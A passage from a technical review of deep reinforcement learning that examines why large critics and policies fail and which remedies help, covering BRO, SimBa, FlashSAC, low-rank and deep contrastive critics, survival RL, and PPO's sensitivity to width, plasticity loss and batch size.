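This is good evidence that one badly designed connection caused much of the trouble on Atari. That connection can't explain the 2021 failures, though, because DrQ's encoder already passed only 50 numbers to the layers that Bjorck and colleagues enlarged. Agents that learn from state vectors have no feature maps to flatten, yet their large critics fail too.

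Neither experts nor pruning helped in the two-hour Atari test, where BBF did well. With SAC, pruning helped on only two of five MuJoCo tasks. Which remedy works seems to depend on the amount of data and the algorithm.

### BRO and the five-million-parameter critic

For continuous control, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained more than 15,000 agents to find out what a larger SAC critic needs. Their algorithm, BRO, has a critic with about 5 million parameters, seven times the usual size. Its first layer and residual blocks compute

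$$h^0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_{\mathrm{in}}x)), \qquad h^{\ell+1} = h^\ell + \mathrm{LN}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_1 h^\ell))\big),$$

where LN is layer normalization. The blocks of 2021 normalized only what went into each branch. BRO normalizes the output of both layers in the branch, so doubling all the weights in $W_2$ leaves the branch's contribution unchanged.

BRO also uses weight decay and periodically resets all its weights. The "optimistic" part is two changes to SAC. Its targets use the average of two critics' predictions instead of the smaller one, and a second actor collects data by favouring actions whose value might be high. After a million steps, BRO reached 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 difficult tasks. SR-SAC, which combines a standard-sized SAC with resets and 32 updates per step, reached that level on 18.

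The researchers compared five critic sizes, from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, at five update-to-data ratios from 1 to 15. Critic size mattered more than the number of updates, although growing the critic to 5 million parameters gave most of the benefit. The largest critic with one update per step did significantly better than a small one with 15, and took a third of the time to train. Larger actors helped much less than larger critics and sometimes lowered the score.

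The new critic worked poorly when Nauman and colleagues put it into ordinary SAC, so it needed some of the other changes. But several of these mattered less as the critic grew. At 26 million parameters, optimistic exploration and smaller batches no longer helped, and a critic of this size trained without resets nearly matched standard BRO with resets.

To compare architectures, the researchers trained BRO with each of three critics on the Dog tasks, where a simulated dog has to stand, walk, trot or run. The best possible score is 1,000.

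| | BRO's critic | Spectral normalization (2021 design) | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Gradient size | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Average Q-value | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60,300,000 |

The critic with spectral normalization had moderate gradients, as Bjorck and colleagues would have predicted, but it could not fit its targets and scored even lower than the plain network. Controlling the size of the gradients was not enough on these tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older design, because Nauman and colleagues had developed the rest of BRO around their own critic.

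BRO and BBF also differ in which techniques help them. Using several real rewards per target helped BBF but made no difference to BRO. BBF's schedules improved BRO only slightly, and only on a few tasks. Classification losses made many of BRO's runs too unstable to finish, although later critics use them successfully.

### SimBa, SimbaV2 and FlashSAC

SimBa's blocks resemble BRO's, but SimBa leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimBa outperforms BRO, which suggests that optimistic exploration is not essential. The paper's own method squeezes the first layer's outputs into the range −1 to 1, so that an unusual state can't produce an extreme prediction, and adds shortcuts from early layers to late ones. This method also matches or beats strong earlier methods on many tasks.

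SimbaV2 goes further and fixes the length of every feature vector and weight vector. In the form that Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, set out, each block and each training update end with a rescaling step:

$$h^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{norm}\big((1-\beta)\,h^\ell + \beta\,\tilde h^\ell\big), \qquad W \leftarrow \mathrm{norm}\big(W - \eta\nabla_W L\big).$$

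Here "norm" divides a vector by its length, $\tilde h^\ell$ is the output of the block's two layers, and the network learns the mixing weights $\beta$. Fixing the length of the weights prevents the weight growth that Lyle and colleagues linked to plasticity loss. But SimbaV2 also trains its critic as a classifier, so we can't tell from its scores alone how much the fixed lengths contribute.

*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar set of parts one by one. FlashSAC's actor and critic each have six layers and 2.5 million parameters, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in the usual agents. It collects data from 1,024 simulators in parallel and stores up to 10 million transitions. For every 1,024 new transitions it makes only two updates, each on a batch of 2,048.

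FlashSAC therefore uses each transition about four times on average. BRO makes ten updates per step on batches of 128, so it uses each transition about 1,280 times. Both agents benefit from a larger critic, so a larger critic can help even without heavy data reuse. FlashSAC's large batches are also consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that larger critics can use large batches safely.

Kim and colleagues started with a plain critic and added residual blocks, batch normalization, a final rescaling of the features, a classification loss with scaled rewards, and fixed-length weights. Performance improved over the course of these changes, and each one made the loss easier to optimize. Fixing the length of the weights, one of SimbaV2's main ideas, helped only modestly, though it helped more when data were limited.

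On robots with few joints, FlashSAC did about as well as PPO. On humanoids and robotic hands it did much better, even though PPO trained on four times as many steps. With FlashSAC, a real humanoid robot could climb stairs after about 4 hours of training in simulation, compared with nearly 20 for PPO. These results support the idea that the value of larger networks had gone unnoticed because the tasks were too easy, but FlashSAC differs from PPO in far more than network size.

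### Encoder, critic and actor

In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged one part of an agent at a time. They used MR.Q, an algorithm whose encoder, critic and actor learn from different signals, on two of the hardest simulated tasks, Dog Run and Humanoid Run. They tried six architectures and five training methods, four of which leave out 60% of the connections for some or all of training.

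| Part | What it learns from | What worked best at large sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The next state, the reward and whether the episode ends | Layer normalization and residual connections, with ordinary training |
| Critic | Bootstrapped targets | The same architecture, with connections removed and regrown during training |
| Actor | The gradient through the critic | Layer normalization and residual connections, with random connections removed before training |

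With a good architecture, the encoder kept improving as it grew, without special training. A large critic did worse under ordinary training, even with normalization and residual connections. It improved when the algorithm repeatedly removed its smallest weights and added new connections where the gradient was largest. The same procedure made large actors unstable.

Ma and colleagues then enlarged the whole agent to 362 million parameters. The original MR.Q failed completely at that size. Residual connections prevented this, and giving each part its own training method improved the score further. The same approach let SAC and DDPG scale up with SimBa networks, while enlarging the networks without it made both algorithms worse. So SimBa lets critics grow larger before they fail, but it does not remove the limit.

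The encoder and critic belong to the same agent and train on the same experience, so the contrast between them suggests that bootstrapped targets make a network harder to enlarge. It does not prove this, because the two parts do different jobs and the researchers tested them separately on only two tasks.

### Limiting what a large critic can learn

In the 2025 work on network sparsity, large SimBa critics improved with a fixed, random pattern of connections. This seems to conflict with the failed attempt to retrain DQN using the connections left after pruning. One possible explanation is that those connections suited a network that had already learned, while a random pattern is not tailored to any stage of learning. No experiment has compared the two patterns in the same agent.

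Zhuang and colleagues limited the critic in another way. They kept every connection but froze the initial random weights $W_0$ in the residual blocks and trained only a low-rank correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 4.2 million entries. With a rank of 96, $B$ has 96 columns and $A$ has 96 rows, so together they have about 490,000 entries. The critic can still use all its random features, but training can change its weights in only a limited number of directions.

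A small experiment shows why this might help. The agent moves along a line of 15 states and earns a reward at the right end. The researchers trained a critic with two layers of 256 units to predict the value of always moving right. The fully trainable network had the lowest error when the targets were the true values, but a rank-1 correction did best when the critic learned from bootstrapped targets, using 500 transitions from an agent that moved at random.

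The full network therefore had enough capacity and could learn the right answers when given them. However, the first test sampled all states equally, while the second used the states the random agent had visited. The result points to bootstrapping from off-policy data as a problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of uneven coverage.

On harder tasks, low-rank critics did best or nearly best in most comparisons with SimbaV2, FastTD3, and a classification-based successor to BRO. They also generally beat randomly pruned critics with a similar number of trainable weights. Zhuang and colleagues attributed this to less overfitting. On Dog Run, the low-rank critic had the lowest TD error on held-out data. But on a task where a humanoid walks over rough ground, it earned the highest score without the lowest held-out error, so less overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

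### Why a cure does not identify the cause

Resets discard weights, pruning deletes them, low-rank training freezes them, and SimbaV2 stops them from growing. Each can help a large critic, so one remedy's success is weak evidence that the fault it was meant to correct caused the original failure. In the four games that Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined closely, pruning alone improved several measures that researchers had linked to poor performance. It reduced the number of dormant units, the size of the weights and the variance of the Q-values, and it raised the effective rank.

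Comparisons that change the critic's training target are more informative. A fully trainable critic outperformed a low-rank one when trained on true values but did worse when trained on bootstrapped ones. MR.Q's encoder could be enlarged under ordinary training, but its critic could not. These results, along with BBF's reliance on a target network, suggest that bootstrapped targets are likely part of the problem. Normalization, resets and sparsity may all work by making a critic less sensitive to errors in those targets. The oversized connection in Atari networks could be a separate problem or could make this one worse.

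These designs add to the evidence that training an actor with gradients through the critic is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. BBF needed remedies even though it has no actor, while BRO and FlashSAC work even though they train their actors through a large critic. Nauman and colleagues' Dog experiment also shows that a critic can fail with gradients of moderate size.

Most of the growth has been in width. BBF, the experts and the pruned networks all kept IMPALA's 15 layers or a similar number. BRO's standard critic has six layers, four of them in its two residual blocks. But pooling let Rainbow benefit from extra depth, FlashSAC learned faster with more layers, and Ma and colleagues made their agents deeper and wider. Still, six layers is shallow, and these designs give little reason to think that a critic with bootstrapped targets would benefit from a hundred layers.

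### Adoption by late 2026

These designs have spread further in research code than in libraries' default settings. Dopamine, Google's library for Atari agents, includes the soft mixture of experts, and BBF's code builds on Dopamine. FastTD3's official code offers a version of SimbaV2 without the fixed-length weights, and Zhuang and colleagues describe SimbaV2 as widely adopted in recent algorithms. Stable-Baselines3 still uses SAC's 2018 network by default.

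PPO remains the usual choice for training robot controllers in simulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy learning has not become the default for controllers meant for real robots, because it has a reputation for slow and unstable training. Large off-policy critics are useful mainly where data are hard to collect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyIK*, taught robot arms to reach a position and hold it to within a millimetre. They trained with PPO on 4,096 simulated arms in parallel, then with FlashSAC on two physical arms, where every transition takes up robot time. Choosing an action took 0.035 of the 33 milliseconds available on an ordinary processor, so the actor could have been much larger and still run in time.

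## Deep networks trained without bootstrapped targets

The enlarged critics of BRO and FlashSAC have about six layers. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained critics with up to 1,024 layers, using an actor-critic algorithm without bootstrapped targets. If bootstrapped targets keep critics small, removing them should make such deep critics possible. But the algorithm also differs from SAC in its loss and its training labels, and either difference could explain the result.

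### How contrastive reinforcement learning works

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described an algorithm for tasks in which an agent has to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. The policy takes the state and the goal $g$ as inputs, and nobody has to write a reward function. The critic estimates how likely the agent is to be at the goal at a later time, giving more weight to sooner times. This probability is exactly the Q-value if the reward is defined as the chance of arriving at the goal at the next step, multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

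The algorithm trains the critic on recorded trajectories. For each state and action, it picks a later state from the same trajectory, $h$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this state is 100 steps ahead on average. The critic is trained to distinguish this positive example from negative examples, which are later states from other trajectories.

It does so with two encoders. One turns the state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns the goal into a vector $\psi(g)$ of the same length. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the score is higher when the two vectors are closer together:

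$$f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

(The paper leaves out the minus sign.) For a batch of $B$ examples, the critic minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}.$$

This is a classification loss in which the critic must match each state and action to their own future from among all the futures in the batch. Suppose a batch has four examples, and one state and action lie at a distance of 1 from their own future and 3 from each of the others. The critic then assigns the correct future a probability of 71%, and training pulls the matching pair closer together and pushes the others apart.

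Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, for a closely related loss, the best possible score is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the Q-value and $p(g)$ is how often the goal turns up in the data overall. Since $p(g)$ does not depend on the action, the action with the highest score also has the highest Q-value. The actor learns by following the gradient of this score through the critic, as in DDPG and SAC.

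The labels record which future followed which action and contain no prediction by the critic, so an error in one state's value can't enter another state's target. The data still change as the policy improves, so some of the difficulty of reinforcement learning remains.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

Wang and colleagues tested this algorithm on ten simulated tasks involving a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They built the actor and both encoders from blocks of four layers, with a residual connection around each block. Every layer used layer normalization and the Swish activation function, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They scored each agent by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near the goal.

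| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

On most tasks, the score rose by a factor of 2 to 50. On Humanoid Big Maze it rose about a thousandfold, but only because the shallow agent almost never reached the goal. Even the 64-layer agent spent just 6% of its time at the goal.

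Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers on Ant Big Maze and at 64 on Humanoid U-Maze. The agents' behaviour also changed with depth. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid threw itself toward the goal and fell over, while with 16 layers it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-Maze.

Scores in the U-Maze were still rising at 1,024 layers. At that depth the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so the researchers gave the actor 512 layers and kept 1,024 in each of the critic's encoders. The actor's gradient remained usable even though it had to pass through one of those encoders. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 for a 4-layer agent.

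Widening the networks also helped, but less than deepening them. On the three tasks used to compare the two, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048. The deeper network was also far smaller, because doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of weights between layers, while making the layers eight times wider multiplied it by 64.

Even without bootstrapped targets, the deep networks needed certain architectural choices to work. Scores dropped considerably without layer normalization, and replacing Swish with ReLU removed much of the benefit of depth. Adding SimbaV2's fixed-length weights let a 32-layer network controlling a humanoid reach a score of 400 in a quarter fewer steps.

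Deeper actors also helped, unlike in most of the work on SAC. On Ant Big Maze, deepening the actor helped more than deepening the critic, and the humanoid needed both to be deeper.

The researchers also tried deeper networks in SAC and TD3. Some of these agents used hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal, so failed attempts also produce rewards. None of the agents improved beyond 4 layers, and some got worse.

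The deep contrastive agents beat the other methods on eight of the ten tasks, but on the two humanoid mazes the 64-layer agent never overtook SAC with a network of ordinary size. The fiftyfold gain in the U-Maze is therefore measured against a shallow contrastive agent that was far worse than SAC.

### One collector and two learners

A deeper agent might do better because it explores more of the maze or because it learns more from the same experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. A collector network acted in the environment and stored its experience in a shared buffer, and a deep learner and a shallow learner trained only on the collector's experience.

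When the collector was deep (32 layers, for example), the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. Both learners trained on the same data, so exploration can't explain the difference. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did about equally badly.

Capacity therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the environment, and collecting such data required a deep agent. Large networks could look useless when tested on a small agent's experience. The link between capacity and data could also explain some of the sudden jumps, since an agent that reaches new parts of a maze gets better data, which makes its extra capacity more useful.

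Depth also changed the values that the critics learned for places in the mazes. In one maze, the ant must first move away from the goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between, whereas a 64-layer critic's values followed the path around the wall.

In another test, the ant trained only on goals up to 3 units from its starting point and then had to reach goals up to 6 units away. A 4-layer network reached only the easiest of these, 4 units away, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached those 6 units away.

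### Where depth did not help

Depth was much less useful offline. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on three fixed datasets, increasing depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two and slightly improved it on the third. Deepening only the critic, with the actor kept at 4 or 8 layers, did not solve the problem. These agents used the same loss as the online ones, without bootstrapped targets, so removing bootstrapping does not guarantee that a deeper network will help.

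Imitation learning, which has fixed labels, also gave mixed results. A version that takes a goal as input improved with depth on one offline ant maze, but plain imitation of a SAC agent did not improve with depth on another.

The agents in the successful experiments also trained for 100 million to 400 million steps, with about one update for every 40 steps, whereas BRO trains for one million steps, with ten updates per step. The results therefore don't show that a 64-layer network would learn well from few samples.

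Contrastive learning is also limited to tasks where the aim is to reach a goal. It suits a maze, but a robot that should run as fast as possible while saving energy has no single state to aim for. So the algorithm can't simply replace SAC on the running tasks where small networks became standard.

### Better objectives need fewer layers

Later work reproduced the benefit of depth but also found that fixing the objective can provide some of it. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) studied tasks that end when the robot falls or hits a hazard. Contrastive learning draws its positive examples from the states before the failure, regardless of how many there were, so an action followed by a fall after 10 steps can look as good as one followed by 500 steps of steady walking.

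They corrected this with the share of the discounted future that the agent survives. For a trajectory with $L$ steps before failure, this is

$$Z = 1 - \gamma^L.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500. A small extra network predicts $Z$ for each state and action, and the actor maximizes $f + \log Z$ instead of $f$ alone. On one humanoid task with 64-layer networks, this and a related change to the critic's loss raised the time at the goal from 22 steps to 266.

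With the correction, scores on the easier ant tasks stopped rising at 8 to 16 layers, while scores on Humanoid U-Maze kept rising up to 256. But an 8-layer agent with the correction matched or beat a 64-layer agent without it on every task in the depth comparison, so depth had partly been making up for a flaw in the training objective.

Giving the critic more informative inputs also helps. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gives it three consecutive actions instead of one, because a short sequence better indicates where the agent is heading. This raised the average success rate by 93% across 11 online tasks, without deeper networks. Standard residual networks may also use their layers inefficiently. *ANCRe* (2026), which learns where to place the shortcut connections, concluded this from tests on contrastive agents with 16 and 64 layers.

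### Predicting the time of arrival

Depth can also help without a contrastive loss. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to predict when the agent will reach its goal. For each future step $j$, the critic outputs the probability $h_j$ of arriving at that step, given that the agent has not arrived sooner. The probability that the agent still hasn't arrived after step $t$ is

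$$P(T > t) = \prod_{j=0}^{t}(1-h_j).$$

If $h_0 = 0.1$ and $h_1 = 0.2$, for example, the agent has a 72% chance of not having arrived after the first two steps. The Q-value charges the agent for each step it is likely to spend on the way:

$$Q(s,a) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(T>t).$$

The critic's labels are recorded arrival times, so its training doesn't use bootstrapping either. If a trajectory ends before the agent arrives, its length gives the critic only a lower bound on the arrival time.

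An agent trained this way learns to reach its goal quickly but has no incentive to stay there. The humanoid reached the goal in under 40% of episodes with 4 layers and in 100% with 32, but it lunged at the target and fell over. The researchers therefore redefined arrival as remaining at the goal for 32 steps in a row, and time at the goal then rose with depth as well.

On 7 of 12 tasks, the new method's 32-layer agents spent much more time at the goal than 64-layer contrastive agents. In a maze four times the usual size, the new method still succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the contrastive agent. The new method did badly on Arm Push Hard, where random exploration rarely brought the arm into contact with the cube.

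*ChronoSRL* (2026), which presents a later self-supervised method, compares several of these approaches at a depth of only 8 layers. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal at least once.

| Method | Humanoid | Ant U4-Maze | Ant U5-Maze | Ant Big Maze | Ant Hardest Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 93 | 67 | 39 | 81 | 41 |
| Contrastive with action sequences | 94 | 66 | 56 | 92 | 70 |
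| Survival | 94 | 85 | 50 | 88 | 34 |
| *ChronoSRL* | 94 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

So an 8-layer network was large enough to solve all four mazes when trained with the right objective. These percentages are not comparable with the times in the earlier table, because reaching a goal once is easier than staying there.

### Whether bootstrapping is to blame

The contrast between deep contrastive agents and deep SAC agents suggests that bootstrapping stops critics from benefiting from depth, but Wang and colleagues changed the loss as well as removing bootstrapping. Their contrastive critic learns by classification, which Farebrother and colleagues found also helps critics with bootstrapped targets. The survival critic is a classifier too, so its success doesn't show whether the loss or the lack of bootstrapping made the difference.

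The labels also differ in how much information they can provide. Picking one future out of a batch of 512 can provide up to 9 bits per example, while a reward that only signals success provides at most 1 bit. Hindsight relabelling gives SAC more frequent rewards, but they are still binary.

The combination lock experiment of Park and colleagues tests bootstrapping more cleanly, because its DQN critics had the same correct values to learn whether their targets used 1 real reward (one-step) or 64. Both critics fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step critic's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Enlarging its network helped little or not at all. This is good evidence that, on long tasks, bootstrapping can prevent a critic from benefiting from extra capacity.

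However, a larger network does help critics with bootstrapped targets in some settings. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) studies stitching, the ability to combine parts of different trajectories to solve a task that no single trajectory solved. Researchers have usually credited this ability to bootstrapping, because it passes values between trajectories where they meet.

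In their test, an agent moves boxes to target positions on a small grid. During training, one of the three boxes starts in place, so the agent only has to move two. In testing, it must move all three. The researchers trained DQN and C-learning (which classifies future states much as contrastive learning does), each with and without bootstrapping, as well as a contrastive agent. None had a separate actor.

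They then replaced the standard critic of two 256-unit layers with one of eight 1,024-unit layers, using the residual design of Wang and colleagues. The larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for methods both with and without bootstrapping, and its size mattered more than whether the targets were bootstrapped or recorded. Contrastive learning, DQN without bootstrapping and C-learning with bootstrapping gained the most.

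This contradicts the strong claim that bootstrapped critics can't use larger networks. But the largest critic had only eight layers, so it doesn't contradict the weaker claim that they stop benefiting from size sooner. The experiment also changed width, depth and architecture together, on a simple grid using 500 million training transitions. In a harder test, agents that had learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, DQN, which bootstraps, solved this almost perfectly, while the methods without bootstrapping did much worse. With four boxes, DQN failed completely too.

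Contrastive learning can also fail on long tasks. It failed entirely on Park and colleagues' eight-cube task, even with a billion transitions of training data.

C-learning could provide a more direct test of whether bootstrapping limits depth, because it has versions with and without bootstrapping. Like the contrastive agent, both learn by classifying future states. Researchers could train both versions on Wang and colleagues' tasks with 4 to 64 layers. If only the version without bootstrapping improved with depth, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything else. For now, bootstrapping is a likely obstacle to depth, but a critic trained without it still needs a suitable architecture, objective and dataset to benefit from more layers.

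### A large network that imitates small ones

A large network can also avoid bootstrapped targets by learning to copy small networks trained with reinforcement learning. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained agents on about 3,000 tasks, including robot control, trading and video games. The agents used standard algorithms such as PPO, SAC and DQN from Stable-Baselines3 and a companion library, with default settings or a fixed set of alternatives. Kulak then labelled the states from each agent's training run with the actions its final policy would choose, producing 9.3 billion labelled transitions.

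A single transformer learned to predict these actions from the history of observations, actions and rewards. With 308 million parameters, it reached at least 80% of the original agent's performance on more than 1,600 tasks and matched it on about 1,000. Collecting the data took 12 weeks, and training this model took six days.

Kulak compared models with 32, 70, 308 and 736 million parameters. Performance improved substantially up to 308 million and then levelled off. But the largest model did not fit in memory with the usual batch of 1,024, so it trained with a batch of 384. The plateau could come from the smaller batch, from the data, or from the measure itself, which counts tasks above the 80% mark, so further improvement on those tasks doesn't raise the score.

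The model shows that a large network can store the behaviour of thousands of agents when its targets are fixed. Like the small students that learned to imitate DQN, it did not have to discover that behaviour itself. Its success also depended on the agents it copied, and Kulak tested it mainly on the tasks they had already learned.

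## Policy-gradient methods, from small controllers to language models

Researchers have blamed the failure of large networks on training the policy with a gradient through the critic and on keeping a replay buffer. PPO and its relatives usually train the policy without that gradient (REPPO is an exception), and they discard their data after a few updates. Yet PPO's standard networks for robot control are even smaller than SAC's, which suggests that those two features are not the whole problem.

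PPO does use bootstrapped targets, but it depends on them less than SAC does. Let $\hat A^{(k)}$ be the advantage estimate that uses $k$ real rewards before the critic's prediction. PPO usually takes a weighted average over every $k$, a method called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A^{(k)}.$$

The average $k$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 real rewards at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, compared with one in SAC. PPO's critic normally trains on targets built from the same weighted average.

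### Policy width and critic width

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo robots to find out which of over 50 design choices matter. To study network architecture, they drew 4,000 random combinations of settings for each robot and ran each combination three times. The policy and the critic could each have one, two, four or eight hidden layers, with 16 to 512 units per layer. The learning rate also varied, from 0.00003 to 0.001. To compare widths, they used the 95th percentile of the scores at each width, which is roughly the best score from 20 random tries.

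Policies that were too narrow or too wide did significantly worse, and the best width depended on the robot. Wider critics had no apparent drawback. On HalfCheetah, the best results came from policies with only 16 to 32 units per layer and critics with 256. Two hidden layers worked well for both networks on every robot.

These agents did not use a gradient through the critic, so such a gradient can't explain why wide policies did badly. An unsuitable learning rate is also a weaker explanation here than it was for Henderson and colleagues' large PPO policies, because the search included lower rates. But Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the usual clipping limit and the usual ten passes over each batch, which suit a network with 64 units per layer. They also scored agents on their average performance over one or two million steps, which favours agents that learn quickly.

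The result for critics fits the evidence about bootstrapping, because real rewards made up much of their targets. But the widest critic had only 512 units per layer, a quarter of the width at which Bu and colleagues' SAC critics diverged.

### Noisy gradients and late clipping

The score-function gradient is noisy even when there is nothing to learn. Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RN-D*, work through a case in which every action earns the same return $R$. Suppose the policy draws a motor command $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient from one sample, with respect to $\mu$, is

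$$\hat g = R\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = \frac{R^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

No action is better than another, so the correct gradient is zero, but noise in each sample's gradient still changes the policy. This noise grows as the policy becomes less random. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, the mean squared gradient becomes 100 times larger. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return removes much of this noise, but not the part that comes from luck or the critic's errors.

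Noise could harm a wide policy more than a narrow one. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. If an output unit has $n$ inputs of typical size $h$, and all its weights move in the direction that raises the output, the output changes by about $\eta n h$. At the same learning rate, a layer eight times as wide can therefore change the policy about eight times as much per step, and some of that change comes from noise. This is consistent with Henderson and colleagues' finding that each update changed their large policy far more than their small one.

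PPO's clipping is supposed to limit such changes, but it takes effect only after a change has passed the limit. For example, if an action that turned out well had a probability of 0.10 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 0.12. If a single step raises it to 0.16, the gradient for that sample becomes zero, and nothing in the objective pulls the probability back to 0.12. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that extra passes over the data could help even with $\epsilon$ set to zero. They attributed this to the same overshooting and to Adam's momentum, which keeps moving the weights after the gradient has become zero.

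Overshooting could plausibly explain why wide policies would need different settings, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the drop Andrychowicz and colleagues measured. Testing this would require varying the clipping limit and the number of passes along with the width.

### Policies that stop responding to the state

Policies trained with PPO can also lose their ability to learn. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo robots, with two activation functions for each robot. The rank of the policy's last hidden layer fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. The policy also became worse at fitting new targets, and this ability dropped sharply around the time the rank collapsed.

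The researchers then increased the number of passes over each batch, much as others had raised SAC's update-to-data ratio. The rank fell sooner, and scores eventually collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. In a collapsed policy, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on constants in the final layer. The agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. In the Atari game *Phoenix*, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the critic did not cause the collapse.

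Clipping did not prevent the collapse. Moalla and colleagues found that the collapse and clipping's failure to limit policy changes make each other worse. Clipping works on one sampled state and action at a time. If the last hidden layer gives two states nearly the same features, an update for one also changes the action probabilities in the other, even when clipping has removed the second state's own gradient. A penalty on changes to the inputs of the last hidden layer's units made the collapse less severe.

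PPO can therefore lose plasticity even though it uses neither a replay buffer nor a gradient through the critic. The study used PPO's usual small networks, without normalization layers, and did not vary their size. It shows that a small policy can collapse, but not whether a large one is more likely to.

### A million parallel environments

Simulators that run on graphics processors have made on-policy data much faster to generate. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the survival game Crafter to run up to 250 times faster, so PPO could train on a billion steps in under an hour. Even with this much data, agents often stop improving long before they master a task, and an obvious possible cause is that their networks are too small.

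Beukman and colleagues found a different cause. They treated each round of collecting data and updating the policy as one step of a noisy optimization. The simplest example is minimizing $x^2$ with a step size $\eta$, when each measured gradient contains random noise with variance $s^2$. Instead of settling at zero, $x$ keeps bouncing around it, and its long-run average square is

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{\eta\, s^2}{4(1-\eta)}.$$

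A step size of 0.1 leaves about 11 times the error of a step size of 0.01. Averaging ten times as many samples per step cuts the error to a tenth. In PPO, the step size corresponds to how far the policy moves in one round, and the noise depends on how much data each round collects.

They tested this on 512 simulated two-dimensional robots, with a network of three 256-unit layers. Agents whose policies could change too much in each round stopped improving, even though their policies kept changing a great deal. When the researchers tightened the limit partway through training, the stalled agents immediately began improving and caught up with agents trained under the tighter limit from the start. The network was the same before and after, so neither a lack of capacity nor lost plasticity had caused the plateau. Retuning the learning rate did not make up for a limit that was too loose.

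The largest test used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics tasks. The previous agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the environment and, according to Beukman and colleagues, stagnated after about five billion steps. With 1,048,576 copies spread over 128 graphics processors, PPO kept improving for up to a trillion steps. Each round collected 256 steps from every copy, or about 268 million transitions. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth also avoided the early plateau on Kinetix, which it had not done on the two-dimensional robots, but it made training too slow to be practical.

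Enlarging the network in response to such a plateau would probably have helped little, because capacity was not the limit. A wider network might even have made things worse by moving the policy further in each round. Large policies may need much larger batches than most researchers could afford. OpenAI Five used both a large policy and large batches, and for Zheng and colleagues' A2C agents, the best batch size and the best network size both rose with the budget.

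But Beukman and colleagues did not vary network size, and they studied only tasks with frequent rewards. Exploration could be the main obstacle when rewards are rare.

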